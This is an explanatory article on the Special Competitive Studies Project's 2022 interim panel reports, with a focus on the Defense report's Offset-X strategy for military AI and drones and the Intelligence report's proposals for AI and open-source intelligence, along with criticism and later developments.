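# The Special Competitive Studies Project's 2022 interim panel reports and their recommendations on AI

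## What are the interim panel reports, and who wrote them?

The interim panel reports are six policy papers on technology and national security. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit group in Arlington, Virginia, published them between October and December 2022. They cover defense, intelligence, the economy, technology platforms, foreign policy and society. All six assume that the United States is in a long contest with China over AI and other emerging technologies, and could lose it. Each paper expands on part of a longer SCSP report from September 2022, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (the Mid-Decade report). The papers were a private group's advice to Congress and the executive branch and had no official standing, although several of the people giving the advice had only recently left government jobs.

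### From a federal commission to a private project

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018 to advise it and the president on what AI meant for national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. It was temporary by law, and its work ended with a 756-page final report in March 2021. According to AI Today (2025), a magazine that promotes SCSP, the team's members decided to carry on in another form because they had worked so well together and demand for their expertise was still strong.

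Schmidt and chief executive Ylli Bajraktari gave a more substantive reason in their preface to SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022). The commission had set out to get AI right, and its members came to think this was "only the beginning". Other technologies could matter just as much to the rivalry with China, so a serious plan had to cover them all.

The new group was modeled on the Special Studies Project, which Henry Kissinger ran for Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s, before he became secretary of state. The new group's name presumably comes from there too. The project brought together people from business, universities and government, and their papers on the country's problems became a book, *Prospect for America*. According to AI Today, Kissinger suggested reviving the model for AI and China. Schmidt, who co-wrote a book about AI with Kissinger in 2021, agreed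 and brought in the NSCAI team. SCSP launched in October 2021, as Bajraktari recalled in *ai helped write this newsletter*.

Bajraktari had been the commission's executive director, and before that chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, one of Donald Trump's national security advisors. Three other senior SCSP officials had also worked for the NSCAI, according to the speakers' biographies for *Six Challenges the U.S. Must Win*, a seminar on the Mid-Decade report at Harvard's Belfer Center. SCSP's bipartisan board includes Schmidt; Michèle Flournoy and Robert Work, who held senior Pentagon posts under Barack Obama; Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security advisor under Trump; and Mac Thornberry, a Republican former chair of the House Armed Services Committee.

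SCSP describes itself as non-profit and non-partisan. Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote in the preface that the project was "privately funded" but "publicly minded". Schmidt, who chairs the project, has also helped fund it through his own philanthropy, which is relevant to the criticism described later.

### The Mid-Decade report

SCSP spent most of its first year on consultations. Between October 2021 and August 2022, it held four board meetings and 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts. Its staff also had over 400 "engagements" with people in companies, universities, civil society and government. SCSP published the resulting 189-page report on 12 September 2022.

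In the introduction, the staff imagined a future in which the United States has lost to China. China has annexed Taiwan, and Chinese companies have displaced American ones in search, cloud computing and social media. Beijing has cut off supplies of advanced chips and rare earth minerals, tipping the United States into a depression. The staff called a losing scenario "plausible" but did not estimate its probability.

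Their scorecard for 2022 was less dire than the scenario. They judged that China led in 5G (the fifth generation of mobile networks), commercial drones, offensive hypersonic weapons and lithium batteries. They gave the United States modest leads in biotechnology, quantum computing, commercial space and cloud computing, and a small lead in AI, with China catching up quickly. They concede in a footnote that these are initial assessments in a field where informed people disagree.

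To explain how things had come to this, SCSP told the story of three technology "battlegrounds":

- **Microchips.** American companies still designed many of the best chips, but a few firms in East Asia made all of the most advanced ones, and 92 percent of production was in Taiwan. Congress had just responded with the CHIPS and Science Act, which put billions of dollars into domestic factories and research.
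- **5G.** Companies with Chinese state backing were on their way to supplying network hardware to large parts of the world, and the United States had no market-ready alternative. In SCSP's telling, only American diplomacy and export controls slowed them down.
- **AI.** In 2017 some 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese Go champion 3–0. China then began investing in a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States, SCSP wrote, had to wait four more years for a comparable plan.

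The evidence is stronger for chips than for AI. The chip case rests on a measurable dependence on Taiwan, which China claims. The AI case rests mostly on which country had a plan and when, and the American plan SCSP had in mind was the NSCAI's final report, which Schmidt and Bajraktari had themselves overseen. Having a strategy document first is some evidence that a country is serious about AI, but weak evidence that it will build better AI.

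The report's title refers to SCSP's claim that 2025 to 2030 would be the decisive window, for which it gave several reasons. China's population and economic trends were worsening, so Beijing's plans had to succeed within the decade, and its leaders might take more risks as time ran out. Its military was building the means to invade Taiwan in the same period. AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and new energy sources were maturing together, and whichever companies and countries established the dominant platforms would hold a strong position afterwards. The European Union and China were already writing rules for AI while Washington debated. Finally, a presidential term would begin in 2025, and only one full legislative cycle remained before then.

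That last reason is about the American political calendar and would apply to any group that wants proposals ready for a new administration. The claim therefore depends on the reasons about China, which are forecasts. If China's decline comes later than SCSP expected, or if a lead in AI proves easier to regain than a lead in network hardware, the window is much less sharply defined.

SCSP then set out six "challenges", which it summarized in *A Competitiveness Agenda*, a chapter of the report. At home, the country needed:

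- a standing process for choosing and funding strategic technologies;
- an industrial strategy to repair its weakness in manufacturing;
- a way of governing AI that the public would trust.

SCSP argued that American diplomats had to win over the many countries that did not want to pick a side. The armed forces had to respond to rivals who had studied the American way of fighting and largely caught up. The intelligence agencies had to master new tools for handling data and pay more attention to foreign technology. On AI governance, SCSP recommended that rules vary by sector, come mainly from existing regulators, and focus on high-consequence uses, alongside non-regulatory measures.

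### The six reports

SCSP has six panels, and each produced one interim report. Ylber Bajraktari, a senior adviser at SCSP, told reporters at a briefing on 26 October 2022 that the Mid-Decade report was the "executive summary" and that six substantive chapters would follow (Project for Media and National Security, 2022). The Defense and Intelligence reports were already out, and the other four were due within four to six weeks.

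The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) announced its papers in short press releases. The first was *SCSP's Defense Panel Releases Interim Panel Report* (2022), followed by releases for the Intelligence, Economy and Platforms papers. SCSP's Foreign Policy paper, *Defending Digital Freedom and the Competition for the Future of the Global Order* (2022), came fifth, and the last release was *SCSP's Society Panel Releases Interim Panel Report* (2022).

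| Panel | Title | Released | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense* | October 2022 | Offset-X, a strategy for using technology to offset China's military strengths |
| Intelligence | *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition* | October 2022 | A new entity for open-source intelligence, drawn from public and commercial information, and a center for economic and technological intelligence |
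| Economy | *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage* | November 2022 | A techno-industrial strategy, meaning a joint public and private plan to strengthen key technology sectors |
| Platforms | *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* | November 2022 | A Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to run a national technology strategy |
| Foreign Policy | *Defending Digital Freedom and the Competition for the Future of the Global Order* | December 2022 | A "digital freedom playbook" for governments, technology companies and civil society groups |
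| Society | *National Data Action Plan* | December 2022 | Wider access to government and private data, with stronger protection for public trust |

"The Future of Conflict" is the title of the Defense report, though it is sometimes mistaken for the name of a panel. People tend to leave out the Platforms panel, which appears under its full name, Future Tech Platforms, in SCSP's list, *The Panels*. Its report dates from November 2022, according to an action plan for fusion energy that the Special Competitive Studies Project (2023) issued as an appendix the following February.

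Four of the interim reports kept the titles of the chapters they developed from in the September Mid-Decade report. The Foreign Policy and Society panels changed both title and subject. The Foreign Policy chapter covered American leadership in general, while the panel's interim report deals with digital repression and how to resist it. The Society panel wrote the chapter on AI governance but then produced a plan for data, so the chapter most directly about regulating AI has no corresponding interim report.

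The panel reports were called "interim" because more work was to follow. Schmidt and Bajraktari had presented the September report as the "why and what" of an agenda and promised to spend the rest of the project on the "how", with detailed action plans over the following year. The fusion plan was one of these.

### Staff papers, without a consensus behind them

Small teams wrote the reports. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Defense Panel Interim Panel Report* (2022) lists four panel staff members (including a research assistant) and a special contributor. The Intelligence and Economy reports list six each, and Ylber Bajraktari was on both the Defense and Intelligence teams.

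These teams also had better-known advisers. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, advised on defense. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security advisor under Trump, advised on the economy.

The recommendations do not represent the joint view of these people, let alone of the 225 experts. SCSP wrote in the Foreign Policy report that its staff had prepared the text and that it was "not a consensus document of all the experts who assisted". The Special Competitive Studies Project (2022) had attached the same warning to the Mid-Decade report on its release. The consultation figures show that the staff consulted widely, but not how many of the people consulted agreed with any given proposal or which objections the staff heard and set aside.

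The press release for the Platforms report quotes praise from former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. SCSP identifies both as its own advisers, so their praise is not an outside review.

### Reception

The September report got the most attention. Roll Call's *High-tech competition with China should be focus, report urges* (2022) covered it on the day of release, as did Williams and Tucker's *US Trails China in Key Tech Areas, New Report Warns*. Williams and Tucker summarized the scorecard, a long list of recommendations, and remarks that Schmidt and Work had made to reporters, but did not test the claims against outside experts.

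On 16 September SCSP held a summit in Washington, where Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, announced a change in thinking about export controls. The United States had long aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For advanced chips, Sullivan said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The choice of venue shows that SCSP was close to the officials making policy, but it is poor evidence that SCSP influenced them, since controls on that scale take months to prepare.

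Interest in the follow-up papers is harder to gauge. The moderator of the October briefing said that an earlier session with Schmidt and Work had set the organization's attendance record. At the October briefing, two participants asked three questions in total before a fire alarm cut the meeting short. Democracy Digest, a blog about democracy and its opponents, covered the Foreign Policy report in December but mostly quoted it. Independent reviews that engage with the argument of an individual interim report are hard to find.

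### Schmidt's investments and the idea of a race

In October 2022, the month the series began, CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the NSCAI, without publicly disclosing the investments. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, called this a conflict of interest. CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rules, and his spokesperson said he had followed them all.

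The same worry applies to SCSP, perhaps more strongly, because the chair of a private non-profit does not face the disclosure rules of a federal commission. SCSP wants the government to spend more on AI and buy more military software, and Schmidt has invested in companies in both fields, including the defense start-up Rebellion Defense. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but it is a good reason to look for support from people with nothing to gain, which SCSP's own advisers can't really supply.

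Other critics object to the idea of a race. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2023 that talk of an AI race with China helps those companies resist regulation. Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote in SCSP's preface that without a competitor like China, many of the same technologies might look like areas for collaboration or ordinary business, which shows how much the framing matters to SCSP's case. They also acknowledged a "long history of misguided anxiety" in America about whether a free society could keep up with central planning.

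SCSP answers that the rivalry already exists and that China is organizing to win it. It can also point to the September report's chapter on AI governance, which treats public trust and sensible rules as a competitive advantage, and to its advice to keep talking to Beijing to avoid miscalculation.

At the October briefing, one participant asked whether the United States could realistically compete in AI without giving up its ethical constraints. According to the Project for Media and National Security's transcript, SCSP acknowledged that China and Russia may gain tactical advantages by ignoring such limits, but still advised the Pentagon to keep its current standards and its testing of new weapons. This reply addressed how the United States should behave in a race, but not AI Now's complaint about who benefits from calling AI competition a race.

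## What did the Defense report want the military to do with AI?

SCSP wanted the US armed forces to use AI mainly to help people decide faster and to run large numbers of cheap uncrewed machines. It also wanted ways to defeat an enemy's AI. *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense* combined these ideas, and several that have little to do with AI, into a strategy called Offset-X.

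An offset strategy uses technology to make up for an enemy's larger numbers. The United States did this with nuclear weapons early in the Cold War, and with precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft toward its end. Robert Work, now on SCSP's board, promoted a "Third Offset" built on AI and autonomy after he became deputy secretary of defense in 2014. SCSP's staff called their strategy "Offset-X" rather than a "fourth" offset because they expected any advantage to be temporary.

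### China's plan for paralyzing US forces

American forces fight as a network. Sensors find a target, communications links carry its location, a commander decides whether to strike, and a guided weapon hits it. SCSP wrote that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had studied this method for over two decades and planned to attack the network, an approach the PLA calls system destruction warfare. Such an attack would cut the flow of information, disrupt the timing of attacks and disable key junctions so that the surviving parts could no longer help one another. A destroyer might still have its missiles, for example, but no longer receive the enemy's location.

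The staff expected China to attack sensors first, then command, then supply. They also wrote that China hoped to leapfrog the United States by moving early to "intelligentized" warfare, which relies on AI and large amounts of data.

The report recommended building on strengths that China would struggle to copy even if it had the same technology. These strengths were experience in combined operations, junior leaders who are free to act on their own, long-distance logistics, allies, and the habits of a democratic society. Some of these are less certain than others. The staff conceded that nobody had seriously challenged American supply lines across the oceans since the Second World War. The PLA's supposed rigidity is largely an inference from its political system, since it has not fought a major war since 1979. In 2022 SCSP also counted twenty years of combat in Afghanistan and Iraq as an asset,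 but in their preface to *Offset-X Evolved* by Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025), Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote that the lessons of those wars were "quickly losing relevance".

### Ukraine as four grids

The Defense report's worked example is Ukraine in the first months after Russia's 2022 invasion. The staff used Work's framework to divide the fighting into four "grids". Greg Grant, a former aide to Work who contributed to the report, used the same four parts to explain Work's thinking in *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025).

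- **Command and communications.** Ukraine kept its data safe and its forces online with help from private companies, and the rest depended on this.
- **Sensors.** Civilians used a government app and a secure messaging service to report damage, casualties and enemy positions. The military used AI to check these reports and feed them into targeting.
- **Effects.** Cheap drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, destroyed Russian vehicles. Rocket artillery hit supply depots, and portable missiles let light infantry stop tanks and helicopters.
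- **Logistics.** Russia invaded with roughly 190,000 troops and soon ran short of fuel, food and ammunition at the front.

AI has an explicit role in only one of these grids. The staff gave no source for that step, and the next footnote cites a briefing by Schmidt and Bajraktari. The war in Ukraine in 2022 was much stronger evidence for the value of good communications, cheap drones and local initiative than for the value of AI.

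### The ten initiatives

Offset-X has ten parts:

1. Spread forces out in small, connected units that can decide for themselves.
2. Lead the world in human-machine collaboration and teaming.
3. Gain and keep an advantage in software.
4. Build backups into sensors, communications, weapons and supply.
5. Help people in rival countries get around censorship in wartime.
6. Disrupt enemy command systems.
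7. Write war plans that account for what industry can actually produce.
8. Make sure allied forces can work with American ones.
9. Set up a new partnership between government and the private sector.
10. Develop "counter-autonomy", meaning ways to defeat enemy AI and autonomous systems.

AI is central to the report's proposals on dispersed units, human-machine cooperation, software and counter-autonomy. It has a supporting role in the plans for dealing with censorship and enemy command systems, and hardly any role in the other proposals.

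At the October 2022 press briefing, the moderator asked whether the United States could keep its dominance in AI. Justin Lynch, who ran the Defense panel, replied that dominance would help but that Offset-X did not depend on it, according to the transcript from the Project for Media and National Security. His answer was calmer than the Mid-Decade report, which describes a race. Offset-X depends on how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, which is largely up to the Pentagon.

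### Small units that can think for themselves

Scattered units are harder to find, and the loss of one headquarters doesn't stop the others. Lynch, Lee and colleagues (2023) explained in *Offset-X*, the second version of the strategy, that "network-based" describes who makes the decisions. Such units should keep fighting when their communications are intermittent.

A unit that loses contact with headquarters also loses the help of analysts there, so SCSP wanted each unit to have AI tools that could sort intelligence from many sources and suggest options. It also wanted units to be able to fool AI-enabled sensors used to find them. The tools would still need fresh data, and the Defense report said little about how a cut-off unit would get it, except that the unit should have suitable equipment and authority.

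Three years later, Lyons and colleagues judged that progress was significant but "far too slow and uneven". Every service had adopted some doctrine of dispersal, and the Air Force had put over $500 million toward its version in the 2025 budget. The Pentagon's main project for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the services still lacked a central framework for guiding spending and measuring results.

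### Human-machine collaboration and teaming

In human-machine collaboration, people and computers share mental work. A planner might split up a problem, leaving software to sift surveillance data while the planner works out what the enemy intends. In human-machine teaming, people share physical tasks with machines, directing uncrewed aircraft, boats or vehicles, or fighting alongside them. Many applications would involve both.

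Teaming would change the ratio of people to machines. Today a large crew operates one ship, but SCSP imagined a few operators directing a swarm of cheap drones that could overwhelm defenses. The military calls such machines "attritable," meaning that commanders can accept losing them. Losses would be heavy. Lynch and colleagues cited estimates by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, that about 90 percent of drones flown in combat in Ukraine did not survive, and that the average quadcopter lasted three flights.

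Both ideas assume that machines are better at handling huge amounts of data, precision and repetition, while people are better at context, intuition and creative exploration. By 2025, Schmidt and Bajraktari were assigning some of the creative work to machines too, writing that AI might find decisive ways to attack that commanders would at first think counterintuitive.

SCSP set three deadlines:

- **2025:** The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office and the services' rapid development offices would have the first teaming systems ready for initial use.
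- **2027:** DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would have developed advanced collaboration tools that forces could use in the field.
- **2030:** Collaboration and teaming would be part of daily operations at every level.

The Defense report recommended that each service write new concepts for using AI-enabled machines and that the Joint Staff write a shared doctrine. A scorecard would track adoption, and commands could reinvest the money they saved. Training centers would give the machines to the mock enemy as well as to the units in training.

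Whether anyone met the 2025 deadline depends on what counts as a first capability. Lyons and colleagues cited existing programs for robotic vehicles, uncrewed ships and drone "wingmen", but mostly described plans. The Army expected its first mixed formations in 2027, and the Navy aimed for 2030. The Air Force is building the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone that flies with crewed fighters, and wants 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). That is two years after SCSP's date for full integration.

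Collaboration has moved faster in at least some places. Lyons and colleagues reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used AI to find, rank and engage targets with about 1 percent of the usual staff, but that most US forces had nothing comparable.

### Software advantage

Drones, sensors and decision aids all run on software, and an army can change software much faster than hardware. SCSP argued that the side that updates its programs and AI models faster may gain a large advantage in battle. It proposed five steps:

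- Finish a new information architecture, with cloud computing, shared data and common interfaces, as the NSCAI had recommended.
- Create military careers for software developers, data scientists and AI engineers.
- Let front-line units write and deploy software for their own equipment.
- Speed up the Authorization to Operate, the security approval that software needs before it can run on military networks.
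- Measure results by speed, security and useful capability delivered to users.

The next version focused most on the software approval process, which the staff had called one of the biggest bottlenecks, based on their interviews with service members and technologists. Lynch and colleagues proposed that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs Pentagon networks, issue approvals that any other agency could adopt immediately. This would save a lot of duplicated work, though a mistake in one approval could spread to every agency that relied on it. They also wanted lighter requirements for less sensitive software. They were more cautious about front-line programming, noting that software fit for combat takes deep expertise.

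Progress since then looks modest. Lyons and colleagues report that only 82 Pentagon programs adopted a faster route for buying software between its introduction in 2020 and March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use it. They list slow security approval as one of the remaining barriers.

### Counter-autonomy

Other countries will use AI and drones too, so SCSP wanted ways to defeat those systems. In peacetime, the United States would look for ways into an adversary's AI-enabled systems and use that access to see inside its territory and its decision-making. In war, it could destroy the systems or corrupt their data or outputs so that enemy troops stopped trusting them.

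Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but has much less effect on a drone that can steer itself. Grant told Manea that this was why both sides in Ukraine put so much work into onboard guidance. A pilot taps a target on a screen, the software locks on, and the drone completes the attack without a signal.

The closest public evidence of American progress is the purchase of counter-drone equipment. The Pentagon sent more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to the Middle East in 2026, according to *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), a government release carried by Newsroom America. Shooting down or jamming drones is only the simplest part of what SCSP proposed. Any work on taking over or deceiving enemy AI would probably be secret, so the lack of public evidence is a poor measure of how much has been done. Lyons and colleagues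 did not include counter-autonomy in their 2025 review of progress.

### Autonomous weapons

SCSP said in a boxed note that Offset-X made no recommendations on lethal autonomous weapons. US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The policy doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

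The note is literally true, but the rest of the strategy makes autonomous weapons more tempting. SCSP wanted drone swarms controlled by a few people, in a war where China would be attacking communications and there would be less and less time to decide. A drone that has to wait for permission to fire becomes useless when its link fails. Massed drones still don't strictly require autonomous weapons, because they can stick to reconnaissance, or a person can choose the target before contact is lost, as Ukrainian pilots do.

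By 2025 SCSP had largely dropped its reticence. Lyons and colleagues called teams of people and machines a "stepping stone" to groups of machines that cooperate with minimal direct human control. They described hundreds of drones coordinating an attack and robotic vehicles carrying out ambushes largely on their own. People would still set the strategy and intent. This reads as a recommendation on autonomous weapons.

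### Would AI reduce collateral damage?

SCSP also suggested, without offering data, that machines might make strikes more precise and so reduce collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property). The idea is plausible, since a robot can get closer than a soldier and take risks to find out who is in a building, but greater precision doesn't help if the military has chosen the wrong target.

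In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, American forces used Maven, a targeting system that the software company Palantir supplies. It descends from Project Maven, which Work had championed as a way to show troops what AI could do. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

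If the intelligence was out of date, human planners using the same file could have made the same mistake. But a system that lets far fewer people process far more targets also leaves fewer people, with less time, to notice that a file is wrong. SCSP's 2022 warnings about bad information were mostly about enemy deception, and it did not discuss this danger. A single strike can't show whether AI raises or lowers civilian deaths overall, which would require comparing error rates with and without the software.

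### The Pentagon's drone programs

In August 2023, ten months after the Defense report, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field, within two years, thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to risk losing in combat. It had reportedly delivered hundreds by its deadline.

The Trump administration has since sought larger numbers of drones, and plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of a single contest, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Two weeks later, he was seeking $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026).

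All this resembles Offset-X, but the deliveries so far look rather different from what SCSP had in mind. Newsroom America reported that the 2026 shipments included about 1,300 attack drones and 100 uncrewed vessels, besides the counter-drone equipment. The shipments went to the Middle East, while SCSP was planning for a war in the western Pacific.

The resemblance is also weak evidence of influence. As Grant told Manea, Work was pressing the Pentagon to buy cheap autonomous systems years before SCSP existed, and from 2022 anyone could see drones being used in Ukraine. The new commands SCSP proposed in 2025 were different bodies from the one Hegseth created.

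### Reception and later versions

Much of the discussion of Offset-X has come from the people who wrote it. Lynch and a colleague, Jung-Ju Lee, argued for the 2023 version in an op-ed for the trade publication Breaking Defense, calling the strategy a starting point for a conversation. *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach* (Waterman, 2025) covered SCSP's launch event for the 2025 version and quoted only SCSP staff.

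Critics of the Third Offset said it was purely about technology and wasn't a real military strategy, and the same criticism fits Offset-X. Grant answered in Manea's interview that a force fighting outnumbered and far from home needs some edge other than numbers. That is a good argument for seeking a technological edge, but it doesn't show that these ten initiatives would provide one. SCSP admitted in 2022 that its ideas still needed a lot of prototyping and war-gaming, and it didn't estimate their cost.

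The May 2023 version turned the ten initiatives into a design for the armed forces. Lynch and colleagues described nine characteristics of a future force and separated what could help before 2027 from what would take longer. They recommended a cheap version of the Air Force's drone wingman, to be improved through software updates. They admitted that listing the capabilities the armed forces need is much easier than working out how to build them. The near-term actions kept the 2025 deadline but now applied it to decision aids, which are much easier to build than teams of soldiers and robots.

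The September 2025 version is more ambitious and more alarmed in tone. It opens with an imagined American defeat over Taiwan in 2027, and replaces the ten initiatives with a "triad" of sensors that supply data, AI that turns the data into decisions, and autonomous machines that carry them out. Lyons and colleagues propose a Digital Command, a Digital Warfare Corps to staff it, and a further command to design and buy the future force. They also want the Pentagon to favor weapons that factories can produce quickly over ones that last for decades. This time SCSP sets spending targets of at least 1 percent of the defense budget for a dedicated innovation fund, and at least 20 percent of each service's procurement money for fast-changing technologies such as drones and AI.

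## What did the Intelligence report want spy agencies to change?

SCSP's *Intelligence in An Age of Data-Driven Competition* (2022) urged American intelligence agencies to use AI at every stage of their work and to take public and commercial data as seriously as stolen secrets. The report covers the "intelligence community", the 18 agencies and offices, including the CIA, that the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates.

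The Intelligence report named four pressures on spy agencies. China was competing with the United States in every field. Officials needed intelligence about foreign companies, supply chains and technologies as well as armies and governments. AI was changing what anyone could learn from data, and private firms sometimes adopted it faster than the government did. Foreign governments were spreading disinformation among Americans.

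SCSP's Intelligence report recommended modernizing technology and staffing, creating an organization for open-source intelligence, setting up a national center for economic and technological intelligence, and exposing foreign influence campaigns early.

### A failure without a Pearl Harbor

Intelligence agencies tend to change after disasters, and SCSP thought the contest with China might never produce one. Even an invasion of Taiwan would probably not be a strategic surprise, because Beijing has stated its aim openly and analysts already watch for the ships and stockpiles it would need. SCSP worried more about a series of small economic moves that Washington would understand too late. Its example was 5G, where American officials had long treated the spread of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE as a business matter.

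It isn't clear that 5G was an intelligence failure. The House Intelligence Committee had warned publicly about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, and better intelligence wouldn't have created an American alternative to their equipment.

SCSP also counted objectivity as an American advantage. Russia's security service reportedly had polls showing that most Ukrainians would resist an invasion, yet kept giving Vladimir Putin best-case forecasts. The contrast with Russia is fair, but American agencies have also made large mistakes, including their false assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

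### AI from collection to delivery

Intelligence work runs in a cycle. Agencies collect information, process it into a usable form, analyze it and deliver the results to officials. SCSP had a job for AI at each step:

- **Collection:** Software would scan public data to help spies and satellites concentrate on the targets that matter most. A detection by one sensor could automatically direct another to the same place.
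- **Processing:** Models would label, sort and connect material, and tag it for reliability.
- **Analysis:** AI would look for patterns across sources and help forecast economic events.
- **Delivery:** Software would write a daily digest for each official, or turn it into audio or graphics for people who prefer those.

SCSP also suggested that an open-source agency could train models on its public data, and other agencies would adapt those models. This is one of the report's more practical ideas, since much of the development could happen without exposing secrets.

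The 2022 report came out a month before ChatGPT. SCSP's second intelligence report, *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024), made generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) its first priority. It redrew the intelligence cycle as four overlapping tasks called discover, generate, fuse and deliver. Machines would gather material, find patterns and assemble reports, while people checked the sources, judged intentions and controlled what went out. This works only if people can check much more material than they could have written themselves.

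Usher and colleagues predicted that the country that adopted generative AI quickly would gain an "insurmountable" advantage. They also predicted that the technology would spread intelligence capabilities to many more players, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent lead for one of them. The second prediction seems more plausible, because most of the tools are commercial.

The CIA already had a tool of this kind, OSIRIS. It belongs to the agency's Open Source Enterprise, uses generative AI to draw insights from public material, and became available for initial use in 2023, according to *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (Pulju, 2024), a roundtable account published in the CIA's journal. So the existing system could adopt generative AI without a new agency, although there is little public evidence of how accurate OSIRIS is. *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for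 Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency has also expanded its use of AI and open sources to help analysts with cyber intelligence.

### Data, security and hiring

SCSP thought the main obstacles to adopting AI were inside the agencies. The agencies had written several AI strategies but carried them out unevenly, and their computer systems often couldn't share data. The report called for common data standards and a shared digital infrastructure. It also proposed a Digital Experimentation and Transformation Unit under the Director of National Intelligence, which would run pilot projects on shared problems. One possible project was a common library of algorithms and training data.

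The staff warned that companies fail at AI when they run disconnected experiments. A unit for pilot projects could easily repeat that mistake, so SCSP wanted each pilot to include a plan for the agencies to keep it going.

On security, SCSP argued that too much caution had itself become a risk. Agencies kept using older software because they had already approved it. They also struggled to clear qualified applicants who had spent long periods in China, even though these applicants are among the people most likely to understand the country. Investigators who have to decide quickly and avoid mistakes tend to deny clearance when they have no good way to judge loyalty. SCSP acknowledged that Chinese intelligence tries to recruit such applicants. It wanted better measures of risk but didn't specify them.

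Hiring was difficult partly because senior government salaries topped out at $226,300, while some AI researchers earned over $1 million. SCSP therefore accepted that many experts would leave after three or four years, and wanted to make it easy for them to return. It also proposed rewarding analysts who learn programming languages, as the CIA does for foreign languages, and requiring experience or training in AI for promotion to the senior ranks.

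### Who should run open-source intelligence?

Open-source intelligence draws on news, company records, social media, commercial satellite images and data that firms sell. SCSP repeated an old estimate that such sources can supply over 80 percent of the information the government needs for intelligence and related work. At the CIA roundtable, the official who oversees open-source work across the agencies put the share at 60 to 70 percent of intelligence requirements. These figures come mostly from people who work in the field, and a percentage is a poor measure of how important the remaining secrets are. SCSP proposed a better test, in which small teams would work on hard problems using only open sources, or compare public data with classified reports.

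Public information can still be hard to get. Chinese websites take pages down or require a real name and a local phone number. SCSP concluded that gathering this information required trained collectors with their own institution. It also wanted to bring back a service that had published translations of foreign media for Americans until 2013.

The idea of a dedicated open-source intelligence agency is at least twenty years old. The 9/11 Commission recommended one, as Scott (2024) recalled in *Why the U.S. Intelligence Community Needs an OSINT Agency*. SCSP set out four options and said the exact form was secondary, but it fairly clearly favored a new agency. It described specific weaknesses in the two options that would avoid creating one and said little against the other two.

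One option was an executive-branch body outside the intelligence community, reporting to the White House or housed in a department such as Commerce or State. It would serve the whole government and could share its work more freely. *Debating Open Source* (Favere, 2024), a review by a CIA open-source officer, cites the argument of Chris Rasmussen, an open-source specialist at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that spy agencies will always put classified programs first. The disadvantage is that the body's staff would be further from the people who know which secrets are missing. To address this, SCSP proposed making a small part of the body a member of the intelligence community.

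Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a similar but narrower proposal for a National S&T Analysis Center, which would track science and technology around the world. The center would be independent, like the National Science Foundation. CSET argued that the laws governing intelligence agencies make it harder for them to share information and to compare foreign capabilities with American ones. It also said that China has more than 60,000 people collecting and analyzing foreign science and technology from open sources. That number shows how seriously China takes the work, but doesn't measure how much China gains from it. The center would also do part of the job of SCSP's proposed economic center, but would not cover most other open-source subjects.

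Another option was a nineteenth intelligence agency, for open-source intelligence. William Usher, a retired CIA official who leads SCSP's intelligence work, argued for it in *The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency* (2024). He wrote that agencies often don't know what data they hold and sometimes pay for the same data several times. A single buyer could bargain for lower prices, vet the sellers and share what it bought. At first the new agency would leave most analysis to others, much as the agency that operates spy satellites does. Its director would have the same rank as the heads of the other agencies, which matters when they compete for money.

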